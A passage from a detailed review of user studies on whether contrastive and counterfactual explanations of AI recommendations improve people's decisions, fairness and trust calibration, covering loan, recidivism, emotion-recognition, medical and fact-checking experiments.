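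Participants also rated the explanation they had received, and Winikoff found no significant differences between the two versions in perceived quality or in whether the level of detail was about right. Perceived understanding was higher with contrastive explanations in one of six scenarios (p = 0.04), which could easily be chance given the number of tests. Ratings and preferences may differ partly because people rated a single version but stated their preference with both in front of them. It is much easier to notice that an explanation leaves out the low battery after reading one that includes it. Real users rarely see both versions, so side-by-side preferences may exaggerate how much the choice matters to them. The groups were also small, with about 35 people each, so the study could have missed modest differences in the ratings.

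### Liking an explanation and using it well

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested how well preferences predict performance and whether preferences change when people have a decision to make.

Their participants looked at 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each plate was above a certain percentage and explained each judgment in one of two ways. Each participant used both types of explanation. The example-based type showed four plates the AI considered similar, and the ingredient-based type listed the main nutrients the AI had recognised.

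In one experiment, people had to predict the AI's decision from the explanation. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the actual decision users would face. In the other experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and had to judge the fat content themselves.

| Measure | Proxy task | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
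| More trusted explanation | Examples (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy overall | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | No significant difference | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% |

When people made actual decisions, their preference reversed and they liked explanations with ingredients more than those with examples. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they did better with examples. They followed 37% of the wrong recommendations with examples and 52% with ingredients, as calculated from their accuracy on questions with only two possible answers. When the AI was right, accuracy was similar with both (78% with examples and 81% with ingredients).

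Only 65 people saw explanations in the experiment on actual decisions, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They think the reversal happened because the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making actual decisions can skim it. In a follow-up, 11 people made the actual decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay closer attention.

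Neither explanation was contrastive, so the results don't show whether people use contrastive explanations well. But they are a good reason to be careful with rankings. Ahn and colleagues' participants had no decision to make and could give the explanations their full attention, so their situation was closer to the proxy task than to a loan officer's work. Nobody has repeated the ranking with people who have to read the complete explanation before every decision, so it might drop in the ranking or stay on top under those conditions.

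Preferences can mislead designers in either direction. Most of Upadhyay and colleagues' participants preferred explanations to reason codes, even when those explanations had led them to slower plans. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, by contrast, people undervalued explanations. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with help from an AI that predicted the risk of default. In one experiment, they undervalued explanations even though these added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. They failed to think through how they would act on each possible explanation.

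The main experiment shows that people sometimes avoid explanations on purpose. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. This fits with people preferring not to know about discrimination they stood to profit from. Participants avoided explanations less when the explanations appeared purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. If a bank asked its loan officers which explanations they preferred, it could therefore end up removing a fact that might have made them overrule the AI, such as the points Jane lost for her age.

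## Whether they lead to better decisions

People's preferences are a poor guide to how well they use an explanation, so researchers have to test its effect on decisions directly. The fairest comparison is with people who get the same recommendation without an explanation, because an advantage over people who get no help may come from the recommendation alone. Such tests are fairly rare. Röber and colleagues cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual explanation method included any evaluation with users.

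### Recognising emotions in voices

Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, found a benefit from one combination of contrastive explanations. Their AI recognises emotions from the way people speak. Zhang and Lim trained it on recordings of 24 actors reading fixed sentences, such as "kids are talking by the door", in eight emotions. They then built three kinds of explanation:

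- Contrastive saliency is a coloured bar, aligned with the spoken words, that marks the moments that mattered for one emotion but not for others.
- A counterfactual sample is a recording of the same actor saying the same words with another emotion.
- Contrastive cues compare the two recordings in words. They state whether the first is higher, lower or similar in shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and share of pauses. An angry voice, for example, is typically shriller, louder and slower than a happy one, at a similar pitch.

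Contrastive saliency compares two emotions by multiplying a moment's importance for the fact (here, "happy") by one minus its importance for the foil ("sad"). Suppose one moment scores 0.8 for "happy" and 0.7 for "sad", and another scores 0.6 and 0.1. Their contrastive scores are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the second moment stands out more, although it mattered less for "happy". This is a graded version of Lipton's idea that an explanation should leave out causes that the fact and foil share.

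Zhang and Lim planned to generate the samples by altering the original recording so that only the emotion would differ. But their classifier recognised the intended emotion in 30.7% of the altered recordings, so they used real recordings in the experiment instead. A system in everyday use would seldom have a recording of the same person saying the same words with a different emotion.

Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 14 who had never played a recording. Each participant belonged to one of five groups, practised on eight recordings with feedback and then labelled 16 more. Participants could spread their confidence over several emotions, and the main outcome was how much they placed on the correct one. Because they made many comparisons, Zhang and Lim counted only p-values below 0.005 as significant.

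| What participants got | Confidence in the correct emotion, against no explanation | Rated more helpful than no explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive saliency | No significant difference | Marginally (p = 0.0443) |
| Counterfactual samples | Higher, but short of the threshold (p = 0.0160) | Yes |
| Samples and contrastive cues | Higher (p = 0.0007) | Yes |
| All three | No significant difference | Yes |

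Zhang and Lim conclude that adding saliency removed the benefit of the other two explanations. One participant who had all three was unsure how to apply them, which suggests they may have had too much to take in. However, the reported comparisons are with the group that got no explanation. The group with two explanations differed significantly from that group and the group with all three didn't, but this doesn't establish that the two groups, with only about 32 people each, differed from each other. Saliency also hadn't helped by itself, so the problem may have been its quality rather than the amount of information.

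The larger limitation is that participants never saw the AI's prediction in the main task. Zhang and Lim hid the prediction because people in a pilot had tended to copy it without studying the explanation. The group without an explanation had to rely on listening to the recording and on what they had learned in practice, while the others got more material about the recording. One participant narrowed down the likely emotions, listened to the samples for each and picked the closest match. Labelled recordings like these would probably help with this task even without an AI.

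Zhang and Lim also used only cases in which the AI was right and its explanations were coherent. Their result shows that people can use a good comparison to identify an emotion, but not whether a comparison would help them notice the AI's mistake or lead them to accept it.

### Adding an explanation to a recommendation

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) tested contrastive and selective explanations in the same experiment and included people who saw a recommendation without an explanation. Their 559 participants, recruited from Mechanical Turk, each read the profiles of 30 real defendants and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each defendant was to commit another crime before trial.

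| What participants saw with the profile | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.71 | 0 |
| The model's risk score | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Risk score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Risk score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Risk score and complete feature attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Risk score and selective feature attribution | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The prediction score is one minus the average squared error. Someone who gives a defendant 7 out of 10 gets 1 − (0.7 − 1)² = 0.91 if the defendant reoffends and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if not. The model itself scored 0.80. The gain is the share of the distance between unaided people and the model that a group covered. (The figure for people who saw only the profile follows from the other gains.)

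The counterfactual groups saw three altered profiles that would have moved the defendant between high and lower risk. The diverse version could change any of the model's six features, while the selective version could change only age, number of prior convictions and severity of the charge. Ibrahim and colleagues chose these three because they carry more weight in the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that US courts use to assess defendants. Complete feature attribution listed, in order of importance, the features that raised or lowered the risk score, while the selective version gave only the most important feature in each direction.

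"Selective" therefore meant different things for the two types of explanation. Selective feature attributions gave fewer reasons, chosen by statistical weight. In selective counterfactuals, fewer features could vary, and outside judgement determined which ones, but participants still had three altered profiles to read.

All four explanation groups did better than people who saw only the profile, but none did significantly better than people who saw the risk score alone. The gain was 0.07 lower with selective explanations than with fuller ones, for both types of explanation. It was 0.09 lower with counterfactuals than with feature attribution, in both the selective and the fuller versions. These differences are less than 0.01 on the prediction score, and Ibrahim and colleagues report no significance test for them. They are too small to count as evidence that contrast or selection does harm,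 and they don't suggest a benefit either.

The counterfactuals may not have been very good. The program generated them at random to make them varied, and some participants complained that the altered profiles had little in common with the defendant's, for instance because of extreme age differences. One objected that the explanations showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently" but not the reasons for its actual decision. Participants also had to choose among 11 ratings, but the counterfactuals only addressed whether the score was above 5, so they would have been little help to someone hesitating between 7 and 9.

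Selective explanations did better in Lai and colleagues' experiment with randomly drawn film reviews, perhaps because the selection drew on other people's judgements of what was relevant. Cutting a list of six features down to the top two gives readers no new information.

A loan study had a more favourable result for counterfactuals. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight for practice. One group had no AI help. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its accuracy in testing (83%). Four more groups saw all this plus a different type of explanation each: similar applications, feature contributions, a rule, or three counterfactual applications.

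Cau and Spano had expected feature-based explanations to produce the most accurate decisions. They set a significance threshold of 0.01, and no type of explanation met it:

- Counterfactual explanations came closest, with a coefficient of 0.39 in log-odds (p = 0.0149). For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, this would mean being right about 60% of the time.
- Feature-based explanations had a coefficient of 0.34 (p = 0.0349).

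The baseline was the group without AI help, and no two groups differed significantly when compared directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counterfactuals led to better decisions than the recommendation alone, or than feature-based explanations, which had nearly the same coefficient. According to the paper's abstract, however, counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy".

Participants found the counterfactual explanations harder to understand than the feature-based ones (p = 0.0152). People who were given counterfactuals also found the AI's recommendation and accompanying figures harder to understand than people who were given no explanation did (p = 0.0389). If the gain in accuracy is real, it came without the ease of understanding that is supposed to make contrastive explanations work.

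The counterfactual and example-based explanations looked almost the same on screen. Both showed three other applications and highlighted the values that differed from the applicant's. Cau and Spano found no measurable effect of the example-based version, so the content may have mattered more than the layout. But this is weak evidence, because the two groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

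### When the recommendation is wrong

People can contribute most when the AI is wrong, but an effect in those cases may not show up in an average over all cases. In both experiments, the more promising evidence for counterfactual explanations comes from the cases where the AI was wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues separately analysed the defendants whom the model had wrongly rated as high or low risk. Only people shown diverse counterfactuals made significantly better predictions about these defendants than people shown the unexplained score (p < 0.05); people shown the selective version did not. This was one of four comparisons, so chance is a realistic explanation. Diverse counterfactuals didn't improve predictions overall, so any gain on the model's mistakes was presumably offset by worse predictions when its scores were correct.

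A counterfactual may expose a model's mistake by making its reasoning look absurd. One participant noticed that the algorithm would have given a defendant a lower risk score with more juvenile charges, which a reader can find suspicious without knowing any statistics. Feature attribution can hide the same problem, because "juvenile charges" looks sensible in a list of important features.

In the loan study, the AI was wrong about three of the eight applications. Participants were right about those only 23% of the time on average. In one of these cases, the AI confidently recommended accepting an application that should have been rejected, and 85.4% of participants agreed.

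In a further analysis, Cau and Spano allowed the effect of each explanation to depend on whether the AI was right. Counterfactuals now had a coefficient of 0.87 (p = 0.0015), and the interaction between counterfactuals and a correct recommendation had a coefficient of −0.84 (p = 0.0133). Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but can sometimes confuse people when the AI is right.

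A more favourable reading is possible. In a model of this kind, the first coefficient normally gives the effect when the AI is wrong, and the second gives the change in that effect when the AI is right. The effect for correct recommendations is then 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03, which is practically zero. On this reading, counterfactuals would have helped people reject bad recommendations without making them reject good ones. Someone who would otherwise decide correctly in 25% of the cases where the AI is wrong would do so in about 44%.

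This is still weak evidence. Cau and Spano ran the analysis after their main test, and everyone decided on the same eight applications, so the result depends on the three that the AI got wrong. The benefit would also be smaller with an AI that made fewer mistakes. Raising people's accuracy on those mistakes from 25% to 44% adds about seven percentage points to their overall accuracy if the AI is wrong in three cases out of eight, but only about three points if it is wrong 17% of the time, as this one was in testing.

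### Fairness

Ibrahim and colleagues also measured fairness, because a decision-maker can become more accurate on average and still treat one group worse. The model didn't use race, but participants could see it in the profile. In every experimental group that saw a risk score, participants lowered the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones. The difference was smallest when the score had no explanation (0.15) and largest when it came with diverse counterfactuals (0.59). Some participants wrote that they expected such an algorithm to be biased and had adjusted for it.

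Lowering someone's risk score is fairer only if the score was too high. A more direct measure of fairness is how much more often participants wrongly rated black defendants as high risk than white defendants. None of the explanations reduced this gap significantly compared with showing the score without an explanation.

Diverse counterfactuals were the only explanations that led people to rate the model's accuracy in line with how accurate it had been in their cases, and only complete feature attribution did the same for fairness. Neither selective version helped with either judgement. No group gave more weight to a fairer model, not even the group that had rated fairness correctly, though all the groups, including the one with the unexplained score, gave more weight to a more accurate model.

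### Judges and hypothetical defendants

The people in these experiments were not professionals, but Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, studied eight sitting US state court judges, who had been on the bench for 16 years on average. All of them worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age, current charge and record to produce two risk scores. A locally agreed table then converts the scores into a recommendation, ranging from simple release to detention.

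The researchers created realistic defendants from records in Iowa. For each one, a judge read the facts and the recommendation, thought aloud and made a decision. The judge then saw a list of counterfactuals, each of which changed one fact about the defendant, and could revise the decision. For example, one more missed court date would have moved a recommendation from A, the least strict option, to B, and one more pending charge would have moved it to C.

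At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for new information about the defendant and revised their decisions accordingly. When a counterfactual mentioned a pending charge, they wanted to know what the charge was. They were puzzled when some changes made the recommendation stricter and others made it more lenient, since a defendant can't have both more and fewer missed court dates. One judge gave up on the question and declared an impasse.

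This kind of misreading could do serious harm. If a judge detained a defendant because an explanation mentioned a conviction the defendant didn't have, the detention would probably violate their right to due process.

After four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation for the remaining four judges, with examples of how to use a counterfactual. Nearly all of these judges could then explain counterfactuals correctly, but they still made the same mistake on actual cases. When the interviewers reminded them that the changes were hypothetical, they went back to their original decisions. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" The judges saw their job as deciding about the person in front of them.

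The researchers had hoped judges would use the counterfactuals to learn about the formula. For example, if one missed court date has a large effect on the recommendation, a judge might look into why the defendant missed it, or trust the recommendation less. Only one judge considered anything like this. That judge would have questioned the formula if a small change had moved the recommendation by several steps, and could imagine using a counterfactual in a hearing to decide which facts to ask the lawyers about.

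Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was the obstacle. Lawyers learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently in the case at hand. A counterfactual about the formula instead changes the defendant's past record, which judges regard as fixed, to give information about the formula rather than the defendant.

There is a simpler possibility too. Several judges said that they paid more attention to the facts of a case than to the risk scores, and one claimed never to look at the recommendations in court. A person who gives a recommendation little weight has little reason to care what would have changed it. (The judges may have underestimated its influence, though. Some of them also described deferring to it in certain cases.)

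The judges' objection doesn't apply to every contrastive explanation. They had just stated their own decisions, so the system could have used those as foils. For example, it could have explained why it recommended regular meetings with a supervisor rather than the release without conditions that the judge preferred, using only facts about the actual defendant, but the study didn't test this. It shows that one form of counterfactual failed with eight judges, and the researchers acknowledge that another display or longer training might have worked better. Since the cases had no correct answers, the study also can't show whether ignoring the counterfactuals made the judges' decisions worse.

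### Need for cognition and expertise

If people have to work to benefit from an explanation, those who enjoy effortful thinking might benefit more. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition. Cau and Spano measured it with six statements, such as one about preferring complex problems to simple ones, and divided participants at the median score.

Among the 192 people who saw explanations, those with a high need for cognition were not significantly more accurate than those with a low need (p = 0.78), nor did they find the task significantly easier (p = 0.47). Using the full range of scores instead of two groups didn't change this. Both groups said the loan details had mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the AI's recommendation and figures.

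Earlier studies had found differences between people who enjoy thinking hard and those who don't, sometimes in tasks where people had to take an extra step before getting the AI's help. Cau and Spano think the loan task may have been too complex and unfamiliar for this trait to matter. Their main test also combined all four types of explanation, so it doesn't rule out that counterfactuals work better for people who enjoy thinking hard, while another type works better for everyone else.

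Studies of experts have so far found clearer differences between types of explanation, although the evidence is weak. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of an AI's output. In several, explanations that used examples or medical concepts were associated with better ratings and improvements on objective measures. Explanations that marked the important parts of an image more often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear.

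This resembles the result for voices, where samples and verbal cues helped and a coloured bar did not. Clinicians can use their existing knowledge to assess a comparable case or a named feature, but with a highlighted area they still have to work out why it matters. The reviewers call this evidence methodologically fragile, though, and they rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. The study of judges was also that small, so it would get the same rating.

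### Why the results differ

The four main studies differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain their results.

| | Task | Decision-makers | Form of contrast | When the AI was right | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Lim | Name the emotion in a voice | Laypeople | Real recordings and verbal comparisons | Always, but its prediction was hidden | Better than with no help |
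| Ibrahim and colleagues | Estimate the risk of a new crime | Laypeople | Three altered profiles | Often wrong | No better than with the risk score alone |
| Cau and Spano | Accept or reject a loan | Laypeople with little experience of loans | Three altered applications | 5 of 8 cases | Inconclusive overall, possibly better when the AI was wrong |
| Yacoby and colleagues | Decide on release before trial | Judges | List of single changes | No correct answer | None once judges understood the changes |

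One especially important difference seems to be that a recording of the same actor sounding angry is evidence about the voice in question, and listeners can judge the similarity for themselves, whereas an altered loan application is evidence about the model. It shows that the AI would have approved someone with a higher income, but gives no reason to think that this applicant will or won't repay. It can help readers only indirectly, by letting them work out whether the model is reasoning badly. That might explain why the loan and recidivism studies found signs of a benefit only when the AI was wrong.

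Two experiments fit this account reasonably well, although neither tested contrastive explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult puzzles with an AI that was right 60% of the time. In visual puzzles, where the task is to find the missing panel in a pattern, explanations written by a language model didn't improve accuracy compared with showing the AI's answer alone. In verbal logic problems from a law school admission test, the explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. This was higher than the AI's accuracy because people followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its mistakes (47.5%, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer).

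Readers can check a written argument about a logic problem line by line against the text, which helps them spot a faulty step. But the type of task may not fully explain the difference, since the researchers used a newer language model for the logic problems. Explanations written by human experts for the same problems reached only 55.5%, so the quality of the writing evidently matters too. Each group had only 20 people.

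In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the AI's answer to a visual puzzle and then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence stayed about the same after the answer but rose significantly after the explanation, even though accuracy had not improved further.

The other experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), used census and student data, which are closer to loan applications. Explanations from a language model made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), however persuasive they were. But people relied on the AI more when they saw a neutral explanation with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03).

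Röber and colleagues did test counterfactuals on data of this kind, and found a significant benefit only from those with ranges. They point out that earlier studies found fairly consistently that people rate ordinary counterfactuals as useful or satisfying, but that their results were mixed on whether people understand the model any better with them. In Röber and colleagues' own study, participants tended to make larger errors when they estimated a price themselves than when they left it to the AI. In a task like that, an explanation could improve results simply by persuading people to follow the AI more often. The same explanation would make decisions worse if the AI were less accurate than the people using it.

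## Whether they bring trust into line with the AI's reliability

An explanation can make people trust an AI more, and may even make their decisions more accurate, without making them any better at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones. Suppose Jane's loan officer decides on 100 applications, and the AI recommends the right decision in 80 of them. The table compares unexplained recommendations with two imaginary explanations.

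| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Followed in total | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 | 74 |
| Explanation A | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 94 | 78 |
| Explanation B | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 72 | 84 |

With explanation A, the officer trusts the AI far more and makes four more correct decisions, but follows wrong recommendations almost as often as right ones (90% versus 95%). Accepting every recommendation would have given 80 correct decisions. Explanation B slightly lowers the officer's trust but makes it much better calibrated. A would still score higher than B on a survey that measured only how much the officer trusts the AI.

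Some of the favourable results for contrastive explanations don't show whether people's trust matched the AI's reliability or was simply higher. Winikoff's experiment found higher trust, but it measured trust with ratings, not behaviour. Röber and colleagues did observe how often people let the AI decide, but they didn't vary how accurate the AI was.

### Four kinds of explanation and two tasks

Wang and Yin (2021) tested this more directly in *Are Explanations Helpful?*. They wanted explanations to help people understand the model, make them aware of its uncertainty and support calibrated trust. They had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people predict whether spruce/fir was the main tree type in an area of forest.

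Each participant worked through 32 cases, and the model was confident in only some of them. For each case, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's and then made a final one, so the researchers could see when the model had changed a participant's mind.

One group saw the model's predictions without explanations. The other groups saw them with one of four types of explanation: feature importance, feature contributions (how far each input pushed the prediction), the most similar known cases, or counterfactuals.

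In the recidivism task, feature contributions met more of the three criteria than the other types did. Counterfactuals supposedly resemble human explanation, but according to *Are Explanations Helpful?*, they did not seem to improve calibrated trust. In the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the criteria. A 2022 extension, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, covered three experiments and added a more complex model. Feature contributions again did better in the familiar task, even with the complex model, and many explanations again met none of the criteria in the unfamiliar one.

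The poor result for counterfactuals is a little surprising, because they contain a clue about uncertainty. If one fewer prior conviction would have changed the prediction, the case was probably close to the model's dividing line, whereas if it would have taken ten fewer, the prediction was probably more certain. But to use this clue, readers have to know that the size of the change matters and roughly what counts as a small change.

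Wang and Yin attribute the difference between the tasks to prior knowledge. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the recidivism task. This explanation is plausible. Most people have an opinion on whether past convictions predict future ones and can consider whether the model's reasons look sensible, but few know how the slope of a hill affects which trees grow on it. However, the tasks may differ in many ways besides familiarity. The 83% figure also relies on participants' ratings of their own knowledge, and people who feel they know about crime may still be bad at predicting it.

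Both tasks in the study had two possible answers, so a counterfactual also showed people why the model had predicted one outcome rather than the other. The study was therefore a fair test of one common form of contrastive explanation, and it found no improvement in trust calibration. This result doesn't show that counterfactuals made calibration worse, and the study didn't test explanations that compare the AI's recommendation with the user's own choice.

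Two later papers describe Wang and Yin's study in ways that could mislead. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) cites it among studies in which explanations made people and AI perform worse together, which is a stronger conclusion than Wang and Yin drew. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) has a table that lists both of the study's tasks under feature importance only, omitting the counterfactual explanations that Wang and Yin also tested.

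Ibrahim and colleagues measured calibration differently in their own recidivism experiment. For each rating, they calculated how much influence the model had had:

influence = (participant's rating − average rating without the model) / (model's score − average rating without the model)

Suppose people who can't see the model's score give a defendant 4 out of 10 on average, the model gives 8, and a participant who sees the score gives 7. The model's influence on that participant is (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75. In every group, even the one without explanations, participants gave the model more weight if it was more accurate on the defendants they saw. But this compares participants rather than cases, and a participant can sense that the model is doing well overall without knowing which of its 30 scores to doubt.

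Participants' self-rated confidence was not significantly related to their performance in any group. This makes trust harder to calibrate, since knowing when to defer to an AI requires some idea of how often you would be right without it.

### Less overreliance and lower ratings

The clearest favourable result on reliance comes from a small medical experiment. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess how well stroke survivors moved. An AI gave its own assessment, with one of two explanations. Feature importance showed how much measurements such as joint angles had contributed to the AI's assessment. The counterfactual showed how the patient's abnormal movement would have to change to become normal. Every participant used both types of explanation.

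With either counterfactual or feature-importance explanations, people did better than they had alone when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. But counterfactuals reduced overreliance on the AI's wrong assessments by 21% compared with feature importance. Therapists relied less on wrong assessments than laypeople did, and their performance suffered less.

In Lee and Chew's study, therapists and laypeople both said they trusted the AI more with feature importance than with counterfactual explanations. They also found feature importance more useful and less frustrating, and were more willing to use it. But they accepted more of the AI's mistakes with it, so a survey would have been a poor way for a hospital to choose between the two.

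The counterfactuals may have worked by making people put in more effort, which could also explain the lower ratings. Lee and Chew had expected people to examine the AI's output more analytically when they thought about how the inputs would have to change to produce a different one. If the counterfactuals did work this way, the benefit doesn't come from contrastive explanations being easier to process, which is what the argument based on Miller's review would suggest.

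With 17 participants, the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The study also compared counterfactuals with feature importance, not with an AI assessment given without an explanation. Feature importance may have increased overreliance, in which case counterfactuals might have been no better than no explanation. Even with counterfactuals, people did worse when the AI was wrong than they would have done alone.

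### Explaining how confident the AI is

An AI can also help people calibrate their trust by reporting how confident it is. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) used contrastive explanations for the confidence score itself, answering questions such as "Why is the model 70% confident and not 40% or less?"

The method adapts a search algorithm that Russell, one of Wachter's co-authors, published in 2019. If x is the person's data, U(x) the model's confidence and T the level the user asks about, the program looks for altered data x′ that keep this sum small:

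‖x − x′‖ + |U(x′) − T|

The first term is the size of the change, with each input scaled by how much it typically varies, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. The second is the distance from the level the user asked about. The new confidence must fall on the other side of T, but the prediction must stay the same.

In one example, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. If he were a manager, it would still predict a low income, but with only 30.1% confidence. Le and colleagues define confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two outcomes, so 57.8% confidence means that the model gives a 78.9% chance of a low income and a 21.1% chance of a high one.

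The study had 180 participants. Half did a task about incomes, and half did one about employees who might leave a company. Within each task, a third of the participants saw examples like the one above in a table, a third saw graphs of how confidence changed with each feature, and the rest got no explanation. Participants then had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so guessing at random would lose points on average.

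Both types of explanation led to higher scores and higher rated trust than no explanation (p < 0.005 for each comparison, with medium or larger effects). But the people without explanations saw only the features and the predicted outcome, so part of the gain in understanding comes from being given the relevant information.

The experiment measured trust but not reliance or calibration. Participants made no income predictions of their own and never had to choose between their judgement and the model's. Le and colleagues counted more trust as a success whether or not the model was reliable, and they left the effect on decisions to later work.

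Even the effect on trust may not hold in every setting. *Counterfactual Diversity*, an experiment on credit scoring with 208 participants, found that counterfactuals improved understanding compared with no explanation but didn't affect trust. Two counterfactuals improved understanding more than four or eight did, which gives some support for keeping explanations selective.

The written answers in Le and colleagues' experiment also show how people can misread a comparison. In the employee task, numbers stood for categories such as job level. Many people who saw the table assumed that the model's confidence rose or fell steadily with the number, and this assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 errors recorded on these features. The graph reduced such errors to 21 of 27 because it showed the levels in between. When a feature did follow a steady trend, some people made the opposite mistake and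 overlooked it. One participant was told that the model was very confident an employee on a daily rate of 400 would leave, and then had to choose between rates of 200, 201 and 247. They picked 247 because it was closest to 400, although the model was more confident for lower rates.

People respond strongly to an AI's confidence when making decisions. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people in two experiments, one on job applications and the other their loan experiment. They compared feature-based explanations of individual cases with general summaries of how the model works, such as rules.

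When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled people's odds of deciding correctly, which here meant following the AI (odds ratio 2.83). Among people who saw the general summaries, this corresponds to a rise in correct decisions from about 49% to 73%. Feature-based explanations raised the odds less (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.03).

This helps calibration only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy. In the loan experiment, most participants accepted a bad application that the AI had confidently recommended.

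Cau and Spano also found that when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the effect of the explanation depended on participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among those with a low need for cognition, feature-based explanations reduced overreliance from about 28% with general summaries to 11%. Among those with a high need, they increased it from 17% to about 24%. Cau and Spano suggest that people who like to think hard may engage more with the explanation and end up rationalising the AI's mistake.

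This result is too weak to justify building a personalised system. It rests on 133 decisions, and the interaction only just reached significance (p = 0.041). The percentages also don't match the paper's regression table, which implies overreliance of about 81% and 62% for the first group and 67% and 80% for the second, at least in the job task. The two sets of figures agree only on the direction of the effects. Still, a reversal like this is a reason not to assume that an average effect on overreliance applies to everyone.

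The reanalysis left out the people who had seen counterfactuals, so it can't show whether contrast affects these two groups differently. It also says that counterfactuals in the original loan experiment improved accuracy when the AI was correct, but the interaction in the original analysis suggests that any benefit came when the AI was wrong.

### Arguments for both sides

Language models can write an argument for almost any answer, so a designer can show people the case for and against a claim and let them decide. Si and colleagues call this a contrastive explanation. They recruited 80 people online to check claims from a game whose players try to fool one another with statements based on Wikipedia. Each person judged 20 claims from a set of 200, half of which were true.

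ChatGPT received ten relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim. In the one-sided version, it gave a verdict with an explanation. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time. In the two-sided version, it wrote one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false, and participants saw both side by side. Other groups saw only the claim, only the passages, or the passages with the one-sided explanation.

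| What participants saw | Accuracy when the one-sided verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| One-sided explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

On claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who saw one-sided explanations were much less accurate than people who saw only the claim, and did worse than chance. Two-sided explanations led to accuracy 21 percentage points higher than one-sided ones on these claims (p = 0.009), but 14 points lower on claims ChatGPT got right (p = 0.008).

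Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, two-sided explanations would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than 40% of the time. They would lower it by about six percentage points with ChatGPT's error rate of 22%, and by about 12 points with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time.

The participants' comments explain some of the losses. Participants most often chose the side with the stronger argument, which works only if the true side is easier to argue. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT's supporting text repeated that he was third, while the opposing text correctly said fifth. Both sounded equally sure, and some people picked the wrong one. In other cases ChatGPT failed to argue for the side it had been given. When both texts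 reached the same conclusion, people took it as a sign that there was no good case for the other side.

The two-sided version also differs from the explanations discussed so far, because it had no verdict to explain. For Jane's application, the two kinds could look like this:

- **Two-sided:** "For approval: she has never missed a payment. For refusal: her income is low for a loan of this size."
- **Fact and foil:** "The AI recommends a refusal rather than an approval because her income is low for a loan of this size."

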